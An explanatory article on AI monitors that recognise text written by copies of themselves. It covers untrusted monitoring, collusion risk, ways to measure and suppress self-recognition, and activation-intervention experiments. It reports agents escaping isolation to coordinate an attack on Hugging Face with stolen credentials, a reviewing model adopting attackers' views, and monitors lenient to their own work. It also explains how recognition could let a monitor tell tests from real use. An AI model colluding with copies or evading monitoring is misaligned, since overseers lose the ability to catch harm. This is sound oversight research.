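# Suppressing self-recognition in AI monitors through training or internal interventions

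## Why it matters whether a monitor recognises its own text

An AI monitor is a language model that reads another language model's outputs or actions and scores how suspicious they are. The two are often copies of the same model, so the monitor reads text it could have written itself. Language models can, to some degree, tell such text from text by other authors, an ability called self-recognition. A monitor with this ability might score a copy's work too leniently, or even cooperate with the copy against the people who run them both. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove the ability, by further training or by intervening in the model's internal computation.

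### Language models, monitors and copies

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model to predict vast amounts of text, most of it written by people, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train the base model on example conversations and reward it for good answers until it behaves as an assistant. Fine-tuning is any later, smaller round of training on chosen examples.

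All training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each text it reads. A researcher with access to a model's internals can read its activations, or alter them during the computation, without changing the weights.

Two copies of a model have identical weights but share no memory. If a monitor treats the agent it is watching as a copy of itself, it must be relying on the style or content of the text it has read, on what it has been told, or on a guess about how developers usually set up monitoring.

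Monitors became useful once language models began to work as agents, running commands, editing files and sending messages over many steps with little supervision. People cannot review all of this activity. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI checks its own coding agents with a system built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. After a session ends, the system reviews the agents' tool use and internal reasoning and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

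The main reason to use a copy of the watched model as its monitor is capability. A weaker monitor may miss what is wrong with a strong agent's work, and the strongest model a developer has is often the one doing the work. Using a copy is also convenient. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* that coding agents already write code and then review their own proposals to merge it, and that a developer who asks for the review in the same conversation saves money because the model can reuse earlier computation.

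An untrusted monitor is a model capable enough that its developers cannot be sure it won't misbehave. Untrusted monitoring means using such a model anyway, because it is capable, and taking precautions against it. The monitor is often a copy of the agent it watches, and the drawback is that any doubt about the agent applies equally to the copy.

Developers most fear collusion here, where the monitor knowingly lets through harmful work by the model it watches. Self-preference is milder and means that a model rates its own output higher than others would, possibly without any plan. It can still do the same damage as collusion. Khullar and colleagues make this point about the lenient self-monitoring they observed, which looked like collusion in its effects although the models were very unlikely to be scheming (pursuing hidden aims against their developers).

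### The argument for suppression

The case for suppressing self-recognition in a monitor runs through four premises.

1. The monitor can tell that a text comes from a copy of itself.
2. It is disposed to favour copies of itself, or to cooperate with them.
3. This disposition changes its verdicts, so that it passes harmful work which it would otherwise flag.
4. Removing the recognition breaks the chain.

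If all four claims are true of a given monitor, its developer has a good reason to suppress self-recognition. But each is an empirical claim about a particular model, and any one can be false even if the others are true.

Premise 1 is false of any model that cannot recognise its own text, and this ability depends heavily on what the other texts are. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) tested a small open model from Meta by showing it pairs of texts and asking which of the two it had written. The model did better than chance against human authors in all four datasets. It also seemed to do well against other language models, but it was using length as a clue, because its own texts tended to be longer. When the researchers trimmed every text to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from human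 writing but lost most or all of its ability to tell it from other models' writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the older Llama 2 could not distinguish its own summaries from those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while GPT-4 was much better at the task. The models in both studies are far weaker than those that developers now use as monitors, so the results show how the premise can fail but not whether it fails today.

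The choice of comparison matters because a monitor of AI agents reads mostly text written by AI models. If the monitor can detect only that a machine wrote something, any resulting leniency will apply equally to all models, and calling this *self*-recognition would be misleading. In that case, a developer could not avoid the problem by using one company's model to monitor another's.

A model might recognise its own text perfectly and still not favour it. Telling the model who wrote a text is one way to test for favouritism without relying on its ability to recognise anything. Anthropic did this with its Claude models. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 shifted their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale when told that Claude had written a transcript, while the smaller Haiku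 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. *The Quiet Bundling*, an essay on the loyalties of coding agents, describes a similar test. The models tested graded 25 pieces of Python code under randomly assigned labels ("Claude", "Codex", a human programmer, or no author) and gave no meaningful advantage to code labelled as the work of their own company's model.

So recent models show little sign of favouritism when they are told who the author is. But grading a labelled snippet is a low-stakes task, and it provides little evidence about whether copies would cooperate if they had something to gain. There is more dramatic evidence on that question.

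In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a single internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

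The agents posted openly on a shared board under names they chose, and none of them had to recognise a peer by its style. The incident therefore provides considerable evidence about premise 2 but none about premise 1. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", so strongly that some risked failing their own task to run experiments that others could learn from.

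It is much less clear that they did this *because* the others were copies. The agents were taking a hacking test, many of them had tasks that could not be solved, and they shared an interest in fooling the program that they believed would score them. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help peers or the collective. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain much of their behaviour. Two different models took part, so the willingness to help does not seem to have been limited to exact copies.

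The July agents had a common problem and could exchange solutions to it, while a monitor instructed to flag bad behaviour gains nothing obvious from letting it pass, unless it has aims of its own that the watched model shares. To explain deliberate collusion, premise 2 therefore has to include more than a helpful attitude to peers.

**Does it change the verdicts?** Premise 3 can fail even if a monitor is more lenient towards text written by a copy of itself. A monitor gives each case a suspicion score, and its developer picks a threshold above which a case goes to a human. If the monitor scored everything a copy wrote one point lower, good and bad alike, the developer could lower the threshold by one point and lose nothing. The discount does harm when it is larger for bad work than for good, because harmful and harmless cases then become harder to separate at any threshold. Khullar and colleagues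 observed this uneven pattern when models rated their own code.

The more serious possibility is that monitors are lenient towards their own text, but not because they recognise it. In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, the leniency came mostly from the layout of the conversation, which presented the work as something the model had just done. Their accompanying post, *Self-Attribution Bias*, reports very little leniency once they removed those cues. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises a different doubt, that a model which got a hard question wrong will tend to endorse a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote that answer.

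The July investigation accidentally produced a third example. Wijk and colleagues had some 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive, and when the investigators asked a second instance to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

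Although this looks like the kind of failure that premise 3 describes, the great majority of those transcripts came from the *other* model. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised a close relative's writing, but it seems at least as likely that a model reading a very long account from one party's side drifts towards that party's view. A monitor would still do that even if it knew nothing about who wrote the text. Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, and were not confident that they would have noticed. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from these particular assistants but thinks that this will probably change.

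**Would removing recognition help?** Premise 4 can be false even if the first three premises hold. The simplest reason would be that the monitor never needed to recognise its own text. Using copies as monitors is common enough that a model may just assume it is watching a copy of itself, and it will usually be right. An intervention that stops it from identifying the author from the text would leave this assumption in place, along with any favouritism it causes. A monitor might also work out who the author is from facts about its deployment, which would take more reasoning but have the same result.

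How serious this is depends on whether the concern is ordinary bias or deliberate collusion. The labelling tests are mildly reassuring about bias, because a model whose ratings hardly change when someone tells it that a copy wrote the text should not change them much when it only suspects so. The tests offer very little reassurance about collusion, since nobody believes that the models in them were trying to collude.

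Even if a monitor already assumes that it is watching a copy of itself, recognising its own text would help it collude. Developers test monitors on harmful examples that they have collected or written themselves. Recognition gives a monitor a way to tell those examples from a copy's real work, which the assumption alone does not. A good score on the test would then be poor evidence of how the monitor behaves in use. This seems to be the best reason to want suppression even when every monitor can guess what it is watching, and it applies only if the suppression is thorough.

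Premise 4 can also fail without favouritism. Copies have the same weights and so, very likely, the same blind spots. A model that missed a security hole when it wrote the code may miss it again when it reviews the code, whether or not it recognises the code as its own. Suppressing self-recognition does not fix this, and a developer who saw the monitor miss such holes could easily mistake the cause.

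None of this refutes the argument, but it does mean that a developer who suppresses self-recognition today is guarding against a danger of unknown size. That is worth doing only if suppression works and its drawbacks are reasonably small. The first question is therefore whether any known method makes a monitor stop treating its own text differently, and whether its verdicts improve as a result. The second is whether anyone can verify this, since a monitor that can no longer recognise its own text and one that still can but no longer reports it may answer every question about authorship in the same way. The third is what the monitor loses. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that developers might use a model's ability to recognise its own text to build resistance to malicious prompts, so a monitor without that ability could be easier for others to fool.

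## What self-recognition is and how it is measured

Researchers have to measure self-recognition to tell whether a method removes it, and the published measurements disagree. Some researchers report that language models identify their own writing more often than chance. Others, sometimes testing stronger models, report that the models can't. Part of the disagreement comes from using "self-recognition" to refer to several abilities, and most of the rest comes from how researchers design their tests.

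### Four abilities with one name

A model can tell two writing styles apart without knowing which is its own. Ackerman and Panickssery found this in the base version of Llama 3 8B. Its summaries were longer than the human ones, and it used length to separate the two, but it took the longer texts to be someone else's. Partly for this reason, it scored better on two sets of news summaries after the researchers trimmed every text to the same length.

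Recognizing a text as one's own is different from finding it familiar. A text is familiar to a language model if the model can easily predict its words, and some famous texts appear so often in training data that models can predict almost every word. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, tested Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a larger relative of the model that Ackerman and Panickssery studied, on Shakespeare, the Declaration of Independence and similar texts. The model predicted each next word with high confidence, but when asked who had written these texts, it gave the answer "Me" a probability near zero. For its own one-sentence news summaries, the probability was 0.85 to 0.88. The samples were small, at about 30 summaries per condition, but the gap is very large.

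A model makes an authorship claim when someone asks whether it wrote a text and it says yes. The claim may not reflect any ability to recognize its own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models a collection of texts to which each had contributed a tenth. GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of the collection. When the researchers asked it who it was, it answered "Claude" half the time.

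Ackerman and Panickssery use "true" self-recognition to mean knowing one's own style *as* one's own. This includes the ability to tell styles apart, but it doesn't require claiming authorship. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 single texts and asked which model had written each. It named the right company for about 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They didn't ask whether it had written any of the texts itself. But a model that knows what Claude's writing looks like, and knows that it is Claude, has what it needs to recognise its own writing, even if it never says that it wrote the text.

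Self-recognition here means a model's ability to treat text differently because it generated that text, whether or not it says so. The definition includes unstated recognition because a monitor can act on it without reporting it. Recognition is explicit if it shows in what the model says about authorship, and implicit if it shows only in the model's processing or output probabilities. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that each of five models was less uncertain about the next word when reading its own text than when reading any other model's, which is a sign of implicit recognition. This measurement doesn't require the model to answer a question about authorship.

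### Two ways of asking

Most studies measure self-recognition by asking the model about its own text, using one of two tests. In the paired test, the model sees two texts and has to pick the one it wrote. The researcher asks twice, swapping the order the second time, because many models favor either the first or the second position. A model that guesses will be right half the time. In the individual test, the model sees one text and answers whether it wrote it. This is harder because the model has nothing to compare the text with, but it is closer to a monitor's situation, since a monitor usually reads one agent's work at a time.

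In the individual test, a model that answers "no" to almost everything will look bad at recognising its own text, even if it is only being cautious. Ackerman and Panickssery avoided this by measuring the probability the model gave to "Yes" instead of using its answer. They counted how often that probability was higher after the model's own text than after another author's. A model strongly biased towards "no" can still score 100% on this measure.

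They ran both tests with about a thousand texts from each of four datasets. Two contained news summaries, and one contained summaries and other information drawn from Wikipedia articles. In the fourth, the model had continued the opening of a human-written document. They also showed the model the source text and the original instructions, because they thought a writer might recognise their choice of content as well as their style.

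In the individual test against human authors, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 57.2% and 61.0% on the news summaries and 65.8% on the continuations. Its 52.3% on the Wikipedia texts was too close to chance to count as success. The base model scored about chance on all of them, between 48.5% and 50.3%.

These scores are low, and a monitor that recognised a copy's work only this well would be a minor worry. The difference between the two versions of the model is more informative, because only the Instruct version has had post-training. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that it probably learned to recognise its own style during that stage.

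The model's losses on trimmed texts in the paired test suggest that length had been a misleading shortcut. Length was misleading on the Wikipedia texts, where people had written the longer answers. The model got better at telling its own answers from theirs once length was no longer a cue.

Another reading is that both models detected the difference in length, but the base model misattributed the texts while the Instruct model correctly inferred that the longer ones were its own. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that this may be real knowledge of how it writes. If so, the scores on trimmed texts understate what the model can do with ordinary, untrimmed text, which is what a monitor reads.

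### Choosing the best text instead of one's own

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found no consistent self-recognition in ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They adapted the security questions that banks use to identify customers. Each model wrote questions meant to help it tell whether a copy of itself had answered. All ten models then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers discarded answers that named a model or its developer.

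Davidson and colleagues conclude that models asked to identify their own answers picked the ones they judged best, whoever wrote them. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time, well below chance. Across the panel, weaker models repeatedly picked stronger models' answers as their own, and the pattern remained when the researchers asked which answer the model preferred.

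Opus and Llama 3 70B were exceptions. Opus often opened with a polite half-refusal and Llama 3 70B with a compliment to the user, and both picked their own answers more often when these openings were visible. In one version of the test, Opus scored 82% on answers with an introductory remark and 62% on answers without one. Opus may still have recognized its answers without the remark, or it may have preferred good answers, which a strong model would tend to write.

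In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. As a rough measure of quality, they used each model's Elo score, a rating computed from people's votes between pairs of AI answers. Models were best at recognising their own text when the other author had a much lower rating, and did worse than chance when the other author had a higher rating. The gap in ratings accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in a given model's accuracy.

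The researchers then estimated how well each model would do against an author with the same rating. In the paired test, 21 of the 23 model set-ups scored above chance, with an average of 60%. The same model with and without step-by-step reasoning counts as two set-ups. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 72%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.0 80B scored 78%. In the individual test, the average was only 54%, with Opus at about 62% and Qwen at 51%.

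An effect seems to remain once the difference in quality is gone. It is hard to say how much of it is recognition, because two models with equal ratings may still differ in quality on a particular task, and St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length or correctness.

Their results explain why earlier findings conflicted. Ackerman and Panickssery got their clearest results by comparing a model's text with human writing, which differs from an assistant's in many ways. Davidson and colleagues used only AI-written alternatives, so a model that picks the better text as its own will be wrong whenever the other author is stronger. Scores should be closer to chance when models see one text at a time than when they compare two.

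### Sensitivity and response bias

The result of an individual test combines two properties of a model. Sensitivity is how well its responses separate its own text from other text. Response bias is its readiness to say "mine" or "not mine", whatever the text. Psychologists had the same problem with memory tests, because some people say "I've seen this before" much more readily than others, and they used signal detection theory to separate the two properties.

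The theory assumes that each text gives the model some amount of evidence that the text is its own. The amounts vary from text to text, but they are higher on average for texts that the model really wrote. The model says "mine" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, and response bias is the position of the threshold. If the amounts follow two bell curves of equal width, both can be calculated from how often the model says "mine":

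d′ = z(share of own texts claimed) − z(share of others' texts claimed)

Here z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0.

Suppose a model identifies 85% of its own texts and 16% of others' texts as its own. Then d′ = z(0.85) − z(0.16) = 1.04 + 0.99, or about 2.03. Now suppose its developer trains it to claim authorship less readily, which raises its threshold by about 1.56 standard deviations but changes nothing else. The model now claims only 30% of its own texts and about 0.5% of others'. Its d′ is still 2.03, even though in conversation it would seem to have lost the ability to recognize its own texts, because it denies writing most of them.

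How the two versions of this model compare depends entirely on the test:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Own texts claimed | 85% | 30% |
| Others' texts claimed | 16% | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Individual test, half the texts its own | 85% correct | 65% correct |
| Individual test, a tenth of the texts its own | 84% correct | 93% correct |
| Paired test | 92% correct | 92% correct |

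When half the texts are its own, the modest version appears to have lost most of its ability to recognize them. When only a tenth are, it appears to have improved, because "no" is usually the right answer. Only the paired test shows that its ability hasn't changed. St. Amand and colleagues gave equal weight to a model's own texts and to others', so a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. But a model that is reluctant to claim texts still loses points under this weighting, as the 65% shows, so some of the low individual scores they report may reflect that reluctance.

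A model can be rather good at recognising its own work and still fail the test used by Bai and colleagues. They asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether they had written each of a thousand texts of roughly 100 words and another thousand of roughly 500. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and the researchers took this as the score to beat. The models averaged 82% on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones, which Bai and colleagues call a consistent failure of self-recognition. But the first model in the table, which does recognise its own work, would also fall short, scoring 84% on such a test.

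GPT-5, Grok 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3 almost never claimed to have written a text. GPT-5 once explained that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues report that these models' precision stayed high, meaning that the few texts they did claim were mostly their own. A model that can tell its own texts from others but is reluctant to claim them would behave this way, though there are too few claims to show whether these models have that ability. The researchers mention that companies may have trained their models to suppress self-recognition so that they don't appear self-conscious.

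Calculating d′ for such models would not help much. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether models could tell word pairs they had produced from pairs they had been given, found the opposite extreme. The models labeled nearly all of their own pairs as their own, so d′ reflected only how often they did the same with the pairs they had been given. When a model answers almost everything the same way, a researcher has to change how readily it gives that answer before calculating d′. For models that judge whether a text is by an AI or a person, *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two ways of doing this that should not affect sensitivity: swapping the order of the answer options, and telling the model that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts are by AI.

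Bai and colleagues also had the models choose each text's author from a list of all ten names. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, and chance was 10%. This test requires a model to recognize its own name as well as its style, and GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as fake on the grounds that no such model had been released. Most answers were famous names. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94% of the guesses on the shorter texts and 97.7% on the longer ones. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether models recognize their own writing, though it is strong evidence about which models they associate with good writing.

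A score far below chance is also a sign of recognition. If a model picks the wrong text in 90% of pairs, reversing its answers gives a detector that is right 90% of the time. An intervention that pushed a monitor's paired score from 85% down to 15% would therefore change its answers without removing its ability to tell the texts apart. The below-chance scores of weak models, such as GPT-3.5 against Opus, show that the model distinguishes the two authors, but it may be doing so by quality, without recognizing the worse text as its own.

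### What the newest models recognise

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Desai and colleagues tested much newer ones on stories, news articles and opinion pieces they had collected from 34 models by 11 companies. They asked which model had written each text, without listing candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for roughly 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right for only 59%, and mostly answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" regardless of the text.

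Even the best of them, Fable 5.2, named the exact model for only 11% of all texts, and for just one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company. A model learns about other models, including its own predecessors, from text available when its developer trained it, so it may easily recognize Claude's writing but be unable to tell the latest Claude from the one before.

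Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon also wrongly attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models. Desai and colleagues connect this with reports that the developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had trained them on Claude's outputs.

These results are good evidence that today's strongest models know enough to recognise their own output, though they do not show how the models would answer "did *you* write this?" A cautious model might still say no. The results also suggest that a monitor may recognise the output of a whole family of models as its own. If a Claude monitor were lenient towards output it recognised as its own, it would probably be lenient towards older Claude models too, and might be towards Kimi K3.

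Experiments by G. point in a similar direction. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct claimed summaries by its base version about as readily as its own, apparently because it could have written them. Its claims also depended on the role it was playing. As an ordinary assistant, it gave the answer "Me" a probability of 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian and 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. When playing the pirate, it claimed the pirate's summaries, and it also claimed a dragon's with a probability of 0.97.

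Monitors also work under instructions that give them a role, so a self-recognition score measured without such instructions may not apply to them. Monitors of coding agents mostly read code, so a score measured on essays and summaries may not apply to them either. When St. Amand and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 one text at a time, it recognised its own summaries, conversations and answers to safety questions fairly well, but it did markedly worse on code than it had in the paired test.

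## How a model tells its own text from other text

An intervention can suppress self-recognition only if it affects the cues that the model relies on. Researchers have identified several possible cues: how predictable the text is, how it compares with what the model was about to write, and whether it has the style of the character that post-training taught the model to play. Models seem to use more than one of these, and the cue that affects how a model processes a text is often not the one that determines its answer to "did you write this?"

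### Surprise and entropy

When a token arrives, a language model has already given it a probability, which measures how unexpected it is. The surprise of a token is −ln p, where p is that probability. Entropy is the model's uncertainty before the token arrives. It equals the average surprise that the model should expect if its probabilities are right:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the unit of both quantities is the nat. Suppose a model has read "The results were" and considers only three next words possible:

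| Next word | Probability | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| mixed | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| odd | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| grim | 0.05 | 2.996 |

The distribution's entropy is 0.90 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 2.996 + 0.05 × 2.996, or about 0.39 nats. This is the average surprise of the next word when the model samples it from these probabilities. If an author uses the three words equally often, the average surprise is 2.03 nats. Such differences add up quickly over a paragraph, so surprise could be an excellent cue to authorship. But low surprise doesn't prove that the model wrote a text. If an author always writes "mixed", the average surprise is only 0.105 nats, lower than for the model's own choices.

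### More certainty after its own words

This arithmetic explains why a model usually assigns high probability to its own text. It doesn't explain why the model's predictions of what comes *next* should also have lower entropy, which G. and Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found in post-trained models. Entropy was three to four times lower on text the models had generated themselves than on other text. The gap between a model's own text and other models' text was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with 70 billion.

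To find out when in training the effect appears, G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3, an open model with published versions from each stage of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It writes its own answers only in the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where it receives a reward for those that pass an automatic check. SFT and DPO were enough to produce some of the effect, although one might expect a model to learn to recognise its own output only during RLVR. The result surprised the researchers. They suggest that post-training may make a model more confident about text in the assistant's style, so that its own output contains fewer surprises, which lowers the model's entropy further. They don't have a complete explanation.

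They did trace part of the effect to surprise. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a fixed context, measured its entropy H, added a single token with surprise S, and measured the entropy again. The relative change roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here (S − H) / H is how much more surprising the token was than the model should have expected. The slope a was similar in every condition, so a more surprising token always left the model less certain than a less surprising one. The constant β was near zero when the model read ordinary web pages and strongly negative when it was about to answer in a chat. So in the chat format, the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers shifted the model's activations along directions that track surprise, its entropy changed too, so surprise seems to be one cause of the changes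 in certainty.

A chat model reads a conversation with markers that label each message as the user's, the assistant's, or the developer's instructions. Much of the entropy effect is specific to the assistant's messages. A monitor usually reads an agent's work quoted inside a user's message, where the effect may be considerably weaker than these measurements suggest. But if a developer asks for a review in the same conversation as the work, the work remains in the assistant's messages.

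*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a test that separates role from authorship by presenting the same message in a conversation as the assistant's, the user's or the developer's. In 13 of 25 open models, the internal representations distinguished the message when it was presented as the assistant's, even if the model hadn't written it. None of the other 12 models could recognise its own messages (p = 0.004). A model may therefore need to represent the assistant role as its own in order to recognise its own text. However, a comparison across models can't show that removing this representation would also remove the recognition.

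### Why predictability is not enough

Surprise affects how a model processes text, but the model may not use it when asked who wrote the text. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct using perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. The model's own continuations of human documents had lower perplexity than the real continuations in 99% of pairs, so the model would have been right almost every time if it had chosen the less surprising text.

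The model's answers barely followed the difference in perplexity. Ackerman and Panickssery measured the correlation between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The correlation was never above 0.16 in any comparison, and it was −0.04 for the continuations. In most cases, the model would have done better by relying on perplexity alone. Perplexity may still explain why models *rate* their own text highly, since that doesn't require judging who wrote it.

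A larger model than Llama 3 8B might recognise its own text by how predictable the words are, but Llama 3.1 70B Instruct doesn't seem to. It almost never claimed to have written the Shakespeare and other famous texts that G. showed it. If it relied on predictability, it should have claimed these memorised passages more confidently than anything else. Anyone who thinks self-recognition is just familiarity has to explain these denials.

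### Comparing an answer with an intention

Besides familiarity, a model can use what it was about to write as a cue. Post-trained models tend to settle on a topic before producing the first word. G. and Lindsey asked models 50 times per prompt to think of a food, a sport or a philosopher and explain their choice. The post-trained model repeated its choices far more often than its base version did.

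The researchers used this habit to study how a model detects a prefill, an opening that someone else has written for its answer. They paired each open question with a specific one. For example, one prompt asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to think of a food and explain why the model found that food interesting, and its partner asked the model to describe haggis and explain why it found haggis interesting. They told the model that they might have written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to finish answering, analyse its response and give the verdict "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

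As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to process later tokens. G. and Lindsey then overwrote the stored results for the user's question with results computed from its partner, without changing any words in the conversation. The swap also worked when they made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it began the analysis, which left the stored results for the answer unchanged.

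In one version, the model freely chose a food and correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its answer. The researchers then swapped in stored results from a question about haggis, while the answer described something else, and the model wrongly reported that the answer was prefilled. They could produce this false alarm in all eight subject areas they tried, though in some areas only by making the swap at a particular point.

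In the opposite version, the researchers asked the open question and forced the answer to begin with "Haggis is". They used five areas in which the model usually noticed such openings, giving "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They then swapped in the stored results from the haggis question, so that the question and the answer matched again. The model now accepted the researchers' words as its own, and the probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

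G. and Lindsey had already located the directions in the model's activations that track entropy and surprise, and they checked whether the swap worked through them. They calculated how the swap changed the information reaching later tokens, then split this change into the part along those directions and the remainder. The verdict did not change when they applied only the entropy and surprise part, but the remainder alone reproduced the whole effect.

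The model's representation of surprise influenced its entropy but not its verdict on whether it had written a text. Explicit and implicit recognition used different pathways, so an intervention that suppresses one may not affect the other. A developer could train a monitor to stop reporting that it had written a text while its processing still changed whenever it read its own text.

The experiment used one model and a handful of short prompts, and the separation may be less clean elsewhere. G. reports that pushing activations along an entropy direction does change whether the same model says it wrote a summary. A model may use different cues to detect a false opening in its own answer than to recognise a summary out of context, even though both tasks are explicit.

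A similar experiment with Anthropic's Claude models also points to stored intentions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. He then added a representation of "bread" to the model's activations at the earlier sentence. The model now often said it had meant the word, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding a representation of a different word didn't have this effect, nor did adding "bread" only after the forced answer. The model's judgement therefore seems to depend on what it was representing before it answered.

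A monitor might be able to use this cue even though it had no intentions when the agent was writing. An intention of this kind is a pattern of activations that depends only on the weights and the preceding text, so a copy of the agent that reads the same conversation in the same format will compute the same pattern. A monitor that reads the conversation as quoted material, after its own instructions, will compute a different pattern, and nobody seems to have tested whether it is close enough to the agent's to be useful.

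### Detection without reaction, and reaction without detection

Researchers outside a company usually can't inspect the activations of its best models, but they can check whether explicit and implicit signs of recognition appear together. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked low-stakes questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those it answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn. In the main comparison, this text argued for the option the model didn't prefer.

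A model detected inserted text if it answered "not me" when asked about it, and resisted the text if it abandoned the text's position in its final answer. The correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. Claude Opus 4.5 showed one without the other in 32% to 40% of trials. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, but their resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended mostly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference.

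This fits the idea of separate pathways but is weaker evidence than the swapping experiment. A model that returns to its preferred answer may simply still prefer indie games, without having recognised anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right without access to the models' internals.

A monitor that never mentions authorship may still be able to judge it well. The researchers found that Claude Opus 4.5 never denied writing its own text, and that under the most favourable questioning it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. But when they replaced an earlier assistant message and simply asked the models to continue, almost none mentioned the replacement.

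Some of the cues were also very shallow. The software Wang and colleagues used to reload conversations inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags when explaining its judgement, and its rate of "not me" answers changed substantially once the researchers removed them. Several models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a programming session as their own if it had succeeded. A developer can strip out formatting tags without changing the monitor, but signs of success are part of the work the monitor has to judge.

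### The default Assistant as a standard of comparison

The swapping experiment doesn't explain how a model recognises a text it sees out of context. G. studied this with personas, which are characters a model plays when given instructions such as "You are a pirate". Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas. G. then had the same model read every summary as each persona and as the ordinary Assistant, and recorded the probability it assigned to having written each one. The result is a matrix with 23 readers and 22 writers.

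For the ordinary Assistant, two measurements predict the claims well. One is an entropy gap:

ΔH = H(Assistant reading p's text) − H(p reading p's text)

One measurement is the gap between how uncertain the Assistant is while reading persona p's text and how uncertain p is while reading it. The gap is large for a pirate and small for a librarian. Across the 22 personas, its correlation with how often the Assistant claimed the texts as its own was −0.81, so the Assistant was much less likely to claim texts from personas with a large gap. The other measurement is the distance between the model's average activations when it is told to be p and when it is the Assistant. This measurement doesn't involve the texts, and its correlation with the claims was −0.88.

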